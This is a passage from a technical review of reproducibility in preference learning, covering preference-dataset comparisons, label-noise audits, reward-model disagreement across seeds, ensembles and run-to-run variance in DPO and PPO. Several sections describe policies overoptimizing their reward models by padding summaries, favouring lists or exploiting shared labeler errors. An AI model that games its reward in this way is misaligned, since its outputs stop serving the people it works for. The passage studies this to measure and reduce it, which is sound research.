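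For the third measure, the team used a language model to convert responses to vectors and calculated how closely the two vectors in each pair pointed in the same direction. HH-RLHF had many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback. Training only on dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones. Similarity is a crude measure of how informative a pair is, since two solutions to an equation can be nearly identical except that one has the wrong answer.

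The largest gap between datasets that Wang and colleagues cite is on a RewardBench category that contrasts good responses with excellent ones. Llama-3-70B scored no more than 60 percent on it after training on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the original HelpSteer, and above 80 percent after training on HelpSteer2. None of the three measures explains this gap. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to label quality, but random mistakes alone are an unlikely cause, because Shen and colleagues found that performance on RewardBench held up until they flipped 30 to 40 percent of labels. The weaker datasets may instead contain few pairs that contrast good responses with excellent ones, or their labelers may have consistently preferred something else.

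### Five datasets with the same training settings

Reward model accuracy is only an intermediate result. Djuhera and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on each of their five datasets, using the same training settings. Their two main base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which they first fine-tuned on the same supervised examples. They tested every model on 14 benchmarks, including IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and HumanEval, which tests programming.

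| Training data | Average, Llama | Average, Qwen | IFEval, Llama | IFEval, Qwen | HumanEval, Llama | HumanEval, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.1 | 56.6 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 72.7 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 80.4 | 78.0 | 67.2 | 80.5 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 64.6 | 78.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 61.6 | 76.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 73.9 | 70.2 | 59.2 | 76.3 |
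| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 69.9 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 84.5 |

TuluDPO had the highest average on both main base models. It also came first on all six other models tested, which ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters and had been trained on different supervised examples. That is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on one base model. Training on the code dataset gave the best programming results on both main models, as its content would suggest.

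Other effects changed with the base model. UltraFeedback lowered Llama's IFEval score by 0.9 points and raised Qwen's by 7.7. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Code-Preference-Pairs lowered Llama's score by 9.9 points and raised Qwen's by 0.3. A team that tested Code-Preference-Pairs only on Qwen would report no harm on science questions, but a replication on Llama would contradict that.

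It is uncertain which dataset ranks second. ORPO finished ahead of UltraFeedback on both main models, but by only 0.13 points on Qwen. Djuhera and colleagues report one score per dataset and model, with no spread between repeated runs, so a difference that small could easily be luck. For the six other models, the ORPO and UltraFeedback totals are swapped between the summary table and the detailed tables. It is therefore unclear which of the two datasets raised SmolLM-3-3B's average from 46.6 before DPO to 49.6, and which lowered it to 45.7.

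The training settings were the same for every dataset, but the amount of training varied with dataset size. Llama and Qwen went through each dataset once in batches of 128 pairs, which meant about 2,100 updates for TuluDPO and only about 80 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 might therefore do better per pair than its average suggests, and a fair test would need equally large samples from each dataset. Size doesn't fully explain TuluDPO's lead, though. The team also built a smaller mixture, UltraMix, by selecting 190,000 pairs from all five datasets, mostly from TuluDPO. UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models, including by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen.

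### Checking labels against reward models

Differences in label quality might explain why some datasets work better. Djuhera and colleagues looked for bad labels by scoring every response with an existing reward model, FsfairX. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the response labeled as preferred had the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. The share was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, where one response in each pair has deliberate bugs.

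These shares don't predict which dataset trains the best policy. Code-Preference-Pairs had the highest share but the lowest average on Llama, and TuluDPO and HelpSteer2 had similar shares but very different averages. FsfairX is also not fully independent of the datasets, because its developers trained it on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, among others. In Stiennon's and Ouyang's projects, two people agreed with each other about 70 to 80 percent of the time, so a mismatch doesn't prove an error.

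However, the mismatched pairs seemed to do harm. When Djuhera and colleagues removed them, the average score rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets on both main models, despite the loss of data. The order of the datasets stayed the same. The removed labels may have been wrong, or filtering may have passed on some of what FsfairX learned from its own training data, which would help even if the original labels were reasonable.

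In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined HH-RLHF with eight reward models, chosen for their high scores on RewardBench. For each pair of responses, they counted how many of the models scored the original labeler's preferred response higher.

| Reward models that match the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
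|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

For more than 25 percent of labels, three or fewer of the eight reward models gave the higher score to the reply the label favours. Some of these labels are obvious mistakes. For example, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the label favours a reply that suggests asking the dog over one that recommends a bed and toys. All eight models gave the reply recommending a bed and toys the higher score.

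Yeh and colleagues treat the committee as an idealized judge whose members correct each other's errors, which works only if the members make different errors. If eight independent models were each right 75 percent of the time, all of them would reject a correct label about once in 65,000 pairs. The committee unanimously rejected 7 percent of labels, so either many labels are wrong or the models share a bias. Shared bias is plausible because developers often train reward models on the same public data, and Yeh and colleagues selected all eight models by their results on one benchmark.

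All eight models in the committee gave the same response the higher score in only 44 percent of pairs. A reward model also cannot mark both responses as bad, because it scores each response and one score is nearly always higher.

To check the committee, Yeh and colleagues asked three new labelers to judge 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The new labelers agreed with the original label more often when more reward models did, so the committee's votes carry information about human judgments. But for many harmlessness pairs, especially those that split the committee, the new labelers said both responses were bad. The original labelers had to choose one anyway, so low committee support for these pairs reflects the forced choice rather than careless labeling.

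The team examined pairs where the new labelers' majority and all eight models opposed the original label. They classed 64 percent of these as plain labeling mistakes and attributed the rest to causes such as subjective questions or both responses being harmful. Because these pairs are a small subset of HH-RLHF, the percentage is weak evidence of the error rate in the whole dataset.

Yeh and colleagues also released a cleaned version of the data. With GPT-4 as judge, a Llama-3-8B model trained on the cleaned data won or tied in 77 percent of comparisons with one trained on the original. That figure may overstate the improvement because it includes ties. If 40 percent of comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each win or tie 70 percent of the time.

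### Do different datasets express the same preferences?

Results could still carry over between datasets if people want much the same things from a response. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for shared preferences in Chatbot Arena, a dataset of people's votes between two chatbots' answers. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons and asked it to name the preferences that could explain each choice. GPT-4o produced 4,469 distinct phrases, such as "simplicity of language", and sorted them into 230 groups. The researchers kept the 21 groups that appeared in at least 1 percent of the comparisons.

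Those 21 categories contain over 89 percent of the phrases. The paper's abstract describes this as 89 percent of the variation across individuals, which overstates the result because the study didn't measure how individuals differ. GPT-4o was also given the winning answer, so it could have produced a plausible reason even for a random vote.

The categories have some support from a test in which fifty participants saw pairs of answers with the winner marked and chose the likely reasons from a list. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70 percent of the time, far more often than reasons taken from other comparisons, and chose "other reasons" only about 8 percent of the time. But they were explaining someone else's vote, so the test shows that the reasons are believable, not that they caused the original choices.

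Vodrahalli and colleagues built the categories from Chatbot Arena and ran this test on conversations from the same dataset. To test whether the structure is general, researchers could repeat the whole procedure on another dataset, such as HH-RLHF, and see whether similar categories emerge. Chatbot Arena's users ask many technical questions, and the most common categories were clarity (48 percent of comparisons), thoroughness (39 percent) and accuracy (29 percent). Data from conversations about personal problems might need other categories.

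Two datasets that share all 21 categories could still produce different models if they weight the categories differently. For example, thoroughness and conciseness are two of the categories, and they often conflict. The weights also affect which model ranks highest. GPT-4 ranked first in Chatbot Arena overall, but when Vodrahalli and colleagues used only the comparisons decided by conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4 third. PaLM 2 fell from sixth place to fourteenth.

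### Would a ranking of methods survive a new dataset?

Papers that propose a training method often claim that it beats an older one, and such a claim is more useful if it holds on other data. The score of method m on dataset d can be written as

score(m, d) = a_m + b_d + c_md

Here a_m is the method's average quality, b_d is the effect of the dataset on every method, and c_md is the extra benefit or harm from that particular combination. When a team compares DPO with PPO on one dataset, b_d cancels out, and the difference is

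(a_DPO − a_PPO) + (c_DPO,d − c_PPO,d)

The two bracketed terms cannot be separated using only one dataset. If the second term is large and varies between datasets, the ranking can reverse even when every team works carefully and trains with many seeds.

c_md may matter for DPO and PPO because DPO trains on the dataset's responses, which other models may have written, while PPO trains on the policy's own. A dataset with responses unlike the policy's could therefore affect the two methods differently. Djuhera and colleagues trained only with DPO, and they note that PPO and GRPO have different data requirements. Their results do show that a dataset's effect can vary greatly with the base model. The code dataset lowered Llama's performance by 9.9 points but slightly improved Qwen's.

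Wang and colleagues found that the format of preference data affects how well a method for training reward models works. They compared Bradley-Terry training with regression, which teaches a model to predict each response's rating. In early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on pairs derived from ratings did poorly. The best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch on direct comparisons of the same responses scored 92.7 on RewardBench, close to the best regression model's 93.0. Researchers who used only converted ratings could have concluded that regression was clearly better, even though much of the gap came from the conversion.

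In Djuhera and colleagues' results, which of two data filters works better may depend on the dataset. The first filter keeps pairs in which FsfairX scores the preferred response higher, and the second keeps only pairs with a large gap between the two scores. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, Llama averaged 52.3 with the first filter and 50.5 with the second. In the team's experiments on UltraMix, the first filter alone gave 51.7 and the second gave 54.0. But the Qwen scores for the second filter match those for unfiltered TuluDPO to within 0.03 points on all 14 benchmarks, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. The figures may contain a copying error, so someone would need to rerun both filters to check whether the reversal is real.

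## How reward models trained on the same preferences differ

Retraining a reward model on the same preference pairs, with only a new seed, also changes its scores. The retrained models usually reach about the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but they can score a policy's responses very differently. When they do, a study's result depends on which reward model the researchers happened to train.

### How equal accuracy can hide different scores

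Suppose in every pair of summaries in a dataset, the preferred one contains one more correct fact and is five words longer. One reward model learns to add 1 point per correct fact, and another learns to add 0.2 points per word. Both score the preferred summary 1 point higher in every pair, so both predict that labelers will choose it 73 percent of the time. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source cannot distinguish the two models, because facts and length increase together there too.

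During training, a policy eventually writes a summary with 20 words of padding and no new facts. The fact-counting model adds no points for the padding, while the word-counting model adds 4. If the starting model is equally likely to write the plain and padded versions, the best policy for the word-counting model at β = 0.5 writes the padded version about 3,000 times as often as the plain one. The best policy for the fact-counting model writes both equally often.

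Reward models trained on the same preferences can fit the data equally well but behave differently on new inputs, a problem called underspecification. They combine many cues, such as factual accuracy and length, and the random seed can affect how much weight each cue gets. The same kind of underspecification can also cause relearning failure, in which a new policy does badly when trained with a reward model that had guided an earlier policy well.

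Preferences also become harder to learn as responses improve. Bai and colleagues tested a reward model on held-out pairs from three stages of their project. It correctly predicted 74 percent of choices between responses from their initial model, 70 percent between responses that an earlier reward model had picked from a larger set, and 67 percent between responses from RLHF-trained policies, even though its training data included pairs from all three stages.

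### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran a detailed early test of underspecification in reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in the pretraining seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

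Two of the tasks used preference pairs, one from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries and the other from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. A third task rewarded summaries for consistency with the source text, and its reward models trained on labels for single examples instead of pairs. Across the 25 models, accuracy on held-out data had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points for the preference tasks and 1.2 points for the third.

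Eisenstein and colleagues compared the reward models' choices using best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16.

| Task | Parameters | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Same pick, shared pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
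|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 58% | 41% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 55% | 44% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time. As the models grew, agreement between models with different pretraining seeds stayed about the same, and agreement between models with the same pretraining seed fell.

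Two reward models can choose different responses from 16 candidates without either choice being bad, because several candidates are often nearly as good as the best and small differences in scores can change the pick. Two random picks from 16 would match only 6 percent of the time. When choosing between just two candidates, reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed about 80 percent of the time.

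The reward models also disagreed before any policy had been trained, since the candidates came from the starting model. Models with similar accuracy can still disagree. Two models that are each right on 70 percent of pairs could agree on as few as 40 percent of pairs if their mistakes never overlap, or on all of them if they make the same mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the average reward rose when a reward model picked the highest-scoring response from the largest set of candidates (64 summaries or 32 helpfulness responses) instead of taking a single sample, a method called best-of-n sampling. When reward models with the same pretraining seed as the picker scored the same picks, the gain was 89 to 94 percent as large as it was by the picker's own scores. With reward models from other pretraining seeds, it was 74 to 81 percent as large. Part of any such shortfall comes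 from selection, because the response with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high. But most of the gain remained when a different reward model did the scoring, so a finding that best-of-n sampling helps should replicate more easily than an estimate of how much it helps.

Agreement between reward models fell further during RLHF. Every 2,000 training steps, the team sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and calculated the correlation between pairs of reward models' rankings. The correlation dropped as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one. One possible cause of the drop is that RLHF tends to make a policy's responses more alike, as Bai and colleagues note, and similar summaries are harder to rank consistently. This similarity cannot explain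 why models with different pretraining seeds agreed less, because all the reward models ranked the same summaries.

The pretraining seed matters for replication because laboratories build on different base models. A team that retrains its reward model with five fine-tuning seeds on one base model will underestimate how much another team's reward model could differ, even if both use the same preference pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained models, so others can repeat the comparison without pretraining their own.

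### Tests on newer models

Later work has mostly varied the seed in fine-tuning. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which responses to label, also tests one reward model setup with five seeds on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. Overall scores varied by about 0.011, but scores in one category, which the paper links to subtle differences in preference, varied by 0.072. If these are standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 1, two runs would typically differ by around 10 percentage points in that category. Someone who compares preference datasets by training one reward model on each could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the data.

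*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reported substantial disagreement using a 2-billion-parameter model, but measured it mainly by the variance of raw scores, which can be large even when reward models have identical preferences.

### Why raw score variance can mislead

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores, so adding a constant to all of its scores for a prompt doesn't change them. The table shows the scores that three reward models give the same two responses.

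| | Score of response A | Score of response B | A minus B | Predicted share who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Model 2 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 88% |
| Model 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 12% |

Models 1 and 2 differ by 10 points on each response but make the same predictions and lead to the same best policy. Models 1 and 3 differ by only 2 points on each response but prefer opposite responses. The sample variance of the scores for response A is 50 for models 1 and 2 and 2 for models 1 and 3, so raw variance is higher for the pair that makes the same predictions. The variance of the score gap between A and B is 0 for models 1 and 2 and 8 for models 1 and 3, which correctly shows that only the second pair disagrees about which response is better.

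Reward models can also differ in the size of the gap while ranking the responses in the same order. If one reward model scores A higher by 2 points and another by 6, the variance is 8 again, yet both rank A first. A team can correct for such a difference in scale by changing β. Counting how often reward models rank different responses first would show disagreements that neither a constant nor a change of scale can explain.

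### Ten heads on one model

Banerjee and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B-it on about 50,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. They then froze everything except the final layer, or head, which turns 2,048 internal numbers into a score. They added nine more heads and trained all ten for half a pass through the preference data. One base model with ten heads takes up about 9 gigabytes of storage, compared with about 90 for ten full reward models.

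The ten heads gave very different scores to the same response, such as a correct answer about who created Superman. On four parts of RewardBench, the variance of the scores for preferred responses ranged from 3 to 14 according to the main description, though a figure caption gives the maximum as 10. The average variance was above 4 in every part. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 2-point gap between two responses would imply an 88 percent preference for the higher-scoring one.

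These figures do not correct for the constant. However, Banerjee and colleagues also calculated the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected response and describe the variance as substantial, so the heads differ by more than constants. This doesn't show how often two heads would choose different responses, since the gaps may vary in size without changing sign.

The design also makes it unclear where the variance comes from. Each head is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers, and for such a model the Bradley-Terry loss has no separate local minima. With many more pairs than weights, all ten heads should end up with nearly the same gaps if they train for long enough, so some of the reported variance may be left over from the random starting weights. But the heads cannot differ in how they represent the text, which is where Eisenstein and colleagues found that the pretraining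 seed made a difference. Ten separately trained models could therefore disagree more or less than these heads do.

Banerjee and colleagues then trained policies using the variance without removing the constant. Their method multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its scores, which keeps the policy close to the starting model where the heads' scores vary widely. Suppose the average scores of two responses differ by 2, the starting model is equally likely to produce either, and each has a variance of 4. With β = 1, the best policy produces the higher-scoring response 1.65 times as often as the other. If the heads also differ by independent constants with a variance of 25, the total variance rises to 29 and the ratio falls to 1.07, even though the difference between the two responses' scores is unchanged within each head.

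To test the variance-weighted penalty with this ensemble, the team trained 80 GPT-2 policies with it and 80 with ordinary PPO, then scored them with the reward model FsfairX. Five percent of the policies trained with the weighted penalty scored below the starting model, compared with 29 percent of those trained without it. Average scores were about the same. But the variances average more than 4, so multiplying the penalty by them also makes it stronger overall. Unless the team compensated for this, the weighted policies may have fallen below the starting model less often simply because they stayed closer to it. A control that applied an equally strong penalty to every response would test whether the weighting itself helps.

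### Ways to combine reward models

Christiano's and McKinney's teams averaged the scores of several reward models, but an ensemble can also combine them more cautiously. Suppose five models score two responses to the same prompt.

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3, 3, 2, 3, 9 | 4.0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Response B | 4, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 3 | 3.1 |

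The mean ranks A first because of a single high score, which may be an error that a policy could exploit. The other three methods rank B first. The median ignores extreme scores, the minimum gives a response a high reward only if every model does, and subtracting the standard deviation penalizes disagreement.

The constant also distorts the minimum. If one model scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the other four do, that model supplies the minimum for every response, and the other four have no influence. Constants distort the median and the standard deviation as well. Only the mean's ranking of responses is unaffected, because averaging the models' scores adds the same constant to every response.

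Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss, 0.01 · (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))², which pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The term adds 5.76 to the loss for scores of 13 and 11, and nothing for scores of 1 and −1. Many other methods use the raw variance to measure uncertainty, according to *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which also looks for an alternative to ensembles that needs less memory and computing.

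### How much ensembles help

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles with synthetic labels. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human labelers and also judged the results. The team trained five smaller reward models on its labels with different fine-tuning seeds, and in some experiments flipped 25 percent of the labels at random. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They describe no correction for the constant, though it may differ little between models fine-tuned from the same base.

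The experiment was a direct example of underspecification. Best-of-n sampling did not overoptimize against the reward model with the worst validation loss, but it did against others with lower losses. A team that chose its reward model by accuracy on held-out pairs could therefore pick one that fails during optimization.

With up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale has its zero. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is 75 percent, but if all scores were 1 point higher, the same rise would be 21 percent. Win rates don't depend on the zero point. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the variance-penalized ensemble beat single models on 57 percent of prompts with clean labels and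 58 percent with noisy ones. With 1.3 billion parameters and noisy labels, it won on 74 percent.

With noisy labels, averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, but taking the minimum score or penalizing variance between the scores did not. In PPO, those two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered performance.

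Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between the five reward models during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20 percent under the variance penalty. A constant offset for each prompt would not change during training, so the growth reflects changes in how the models scored the policy's responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and compared ensembles of five models with different fine-tuning seeds to ensembles of five with different pretraining seeds. The table shows how often best-of-n responses chosen using the 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the starting model's responses, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. Each summary was chosen from 64 candidates and each helpfulness response from 32.

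| Combination | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, fine-tuning seeds | Helpfulness, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Average single model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

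Every ensemble beat the average single model, and ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds. The formula for combining the models' scores mattered less. The mean was best for these large models, although cautious formulas did slightly better for the smallest models on summaries.

Differences were much larger in RLHF, where the policy can move further from the starting model. The next table gives the judge's average score for policies trained on helpfulness with the smallest reward models. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' rewards.

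| KL penalty weight β | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward made little difference to the policy's performance. As the penalty weakened, the policy trained on a single reward model got worse and then collapsed. The policy trained on the pretraining-seed ensemble did much better, but its score also fell at the weakest penalty, so the ensemble delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it.

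This conclusion is less optimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, possibly because of where their labels came from. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to supply the labels and judge the policies, so apart from the random flips, the labels could not be biased relative to the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues' evaluation had a similar weakness because their T5 judge was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models, so they repeated part of it with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimization in RLHF than the T5 judge's did.

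### Errors that all members share

Let the score from member i of an ensemble be

r_i(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(x, y) + s_i(x, y)

Here r* is the true quality, b is an error that every member makes, and s_i is an error specific to one member's seed. If the seed errors have variance v and any two members' seed errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean of k members has variance

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

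With five members, averaging removes 16 percent of the variance when ρ = 0.8 and 40 percent when ρ = 0.5. This fits the advantage of ensembles whose members have different pretraining seeds, since their errors are less similar. The formula leaves out the shared error b, which adding members does not reduce. Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't correct it either, because an error that all members share does not increase the standard deviation.

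Reward models can share errors that come from their labels. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work, apparently because few people checked them. If that preference is strong enough for one reward model to learn, every reward model trained on the same labels will probably learn it too. An ensemble would then reward broken links, and repeating the training with many seeds would give the same result each time. To find the error, researchers would need new labelers who test the links.

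Other shared errors have no obvious source in the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness data were formatted as lists. After RLHF, lists made up roughly half the responses from policies trained on three of the five ensemble members, and from the policy trained on the full ensemble. In summarization, the labels did contain a slight preference for longer texts, but the ensemble-trained policy doubled the length of its summaries, far beyond anything in the training data. Policies trained to keep summaries factually consistent wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, which reduced the chances for error.

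Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how ensembles extrapolate. The reward models in an ensemble tend to give different scores to responses near the boundary between good and bad, where the data are consistent with more than one judgment. Far from the training data, the models can all extend the same pattern in the same direction, so similar scores there are not a sign that the scores are correct.

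### Reward models from separate halves of the data

Changing the seed affects how a reward model learns from a dataset, but not which preference pairs it is trained on. Bai and colleagues varied the pairs by splitting their data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies on one reward model's scores and also scored those policies with the other. Both scores should rise if a policy improves in ways that matter to labelers, but only the first model's score should keep rising if the policy exploits errors specific to that model.

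Both scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave the policy a higher average score than the other one did. The team repeated the test with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

Bai and colleagues caution that the test is inconclusive because both reward models may fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the two reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data, which limits how much they can differ. Overoptimization may therefore be greater than the gap between the scores. A separate human evaluation also suggested overoptimization. When crowdworkers compared versions of a policy from different points in training, the improvement did not match what the reward model predicted.

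The split also does not separate the labelers. At one stage of the project, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied around 80 percent of the data, so a random split would put judgments from most of them in both halves. Both reward models would then learn any habit those people had in common, such as favoring answers with web addresses that they never opened. Putting all of each labeler's judgments in one half would test whether the reward depends on particular people, but it would not detect a habit shared by the whole pool.

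## How much repeated training runs differ, and how evaluation noise is separated out

Two runs of the same training code usually produce different policies, even when the reward model is frozen. Researchers can see the difference only through an evaluation, which has random variation of its own. A gap between two scores may therefore come from a difference in method, variation between training runs or noise in the evaluation.

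### What a new seed changes

In DPO, the preference pairs are fixed before training starts, so every run learns from the same responses and labels. A new seed changes the order of the pairs and the random starting values of any weights that researchers add to the model. Many teams train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, and part of the adapter starts at random.

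PPO and GRPO train on responses generated during the run, so the seed also changes the data. Two runs with different seeds will sample different summaries of the same Reddit post. The reward model scores these different texts, which changes the two policies in different ways. Each policy then generates its own next batch, so a small early difference can grow over thousands of updates.

In GRPO, the same response can have different effects in two runs, because the algorithm compares each response's score with the average for its group. Suppose the reward model scores four responses to a prompt 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average is 3, so the algorithm neither encourages nor discourages the response that scored 3. If the last response had scored 2 instead of 6, the average would be 2, and training would make the response that scored 3 more likely.

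Training runs with the same seed can still produce different models, because graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which slightly changes the rounding errors. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model twice with its original seed, code, data and starting weights. After the same safety training, the repeated models were only slightly more similar to the original in which harmful requests they refused than models trained with other seeds. A DPO run is far shorter than that pretraining, which covered 100 billion tokens, so it has less time to diverge.

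A project that collects labels on its own models' outputs can't rerun its whole process on the same data. Bai and colleagues, for example, had crowdworkers compare responses from policies already trained with RLHF. If they retrained those policies with a new seed, the policies would write different responses, and the team would have to collect new comparisons. Such a project can rerun its last stage from saved data, but repeating the whole process would be a replication with new data.

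### Repeated DPO and PPO runs

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, report one of the smallest spreads between runs. They trained models to choose a strategy for a mathematics problem and carry it out well, using preference pairs built from solutions scored by an AI judge. They compared ordinary DPO with their own variant, using three seeds that changed the order of the data and pairs and the starting weights of an added layer. On one test set, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 65.3 percent with ordinary DPO (standard deviation between runs 0.4 points) and 69.8 percent with the variant (0.3 points). Across seven base models and three test sets, every standard deviation was between 0.3 and 0.5 points.

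The reported 4.5-point gain is about ten times the spread between runs, but the statistics have several problems. The paper gives p-values below 0.0001 for all 21 comparisons between the two methods, but with three pairs of runs, the published t-statistics of 14.6 to 18.6 correspond to p-values of about 0.003 to 0.005. None of these meets the paper's threshold of 0.0024, which is corrected for the 21 comparisons.

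Each test set also has only 150 problems, so scores from a single pass can only move in steps of two thirds of a point. The paper describes the starting model's score of 64.2 percent as the result of a single deterministic evaluation, but a single pass can't produce that score. The standard deviations are also suspiciously uniform. If scores follow a bell curve, we would expect at most 53 percent of standard deviations estimated from three runs to fall between 0.25 and 0.55, whatever the true standard deviation, but all 42 in the results table do. The gain may still be real, but the reported standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points are a poor guide to how much DPO runs vary.

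Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence with a five-seed test in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They trained models to reconstruct a short text from the numbers a language model computes while reading it. They sampled eight reconstructions of each text, and another language model scored how well each preserved the main point and a specific detail. They combined these scores with a check on names and numbers to decide which reconstruction in each pair was preferred.

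On a scale from 0 to 1, DPO raised the average score for the main point by 0.089 and for details by 0.070, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.010 and 0.009. Zhao and colleagues calculated each gain by comparing the model before and after DPO within the same seed, which removes variation that affects both scores equally. With five seeds, the main-point gain has a standard error of about 0.0045, so one lucky run is very unlikely to explain it. But the same language model supplied the training scores and the final evaluation, so any fault in its scoring would affect every run.

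The same spread casts doubt on smaller differences in the paper. Zhao and colleagues tried several formulas for combining the scores, with one run each. Rewarding only the main point gave a main-point score of 0.363. Rewarding names and numbers as well gave 0.344, and the formula they adopted, which also rewards details, gave 0.334. If each result has a standard deviation of 0.010 between runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.014. There is then moderate evidence that the first formula beats the third on this score, but almost none that the second beats the third.

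The main experiments also used DPO in up to six rounds. At the start of each round, the latest model wrote new reconstructions, and the judge scored them to make new preference pairs. Because a program can label the new outputs whenever someone repeats the process with another seed, this kind of training is much cheaper to replicate than training that depends on human labelers.

A reproduction of Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project used four seeds for PPO. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO, and 29 percent scored below the starting model, so a team that trained only one could have found that RLHF made the model worse. GPT-2 is small, so the failure rate may be very different for larger models. Reinforcement learning isn't always noisier than DPO. In Liu and colleagues' study of political opinions, the two methods had similar standard deviations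 between seeds for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Averages and particular behaviours

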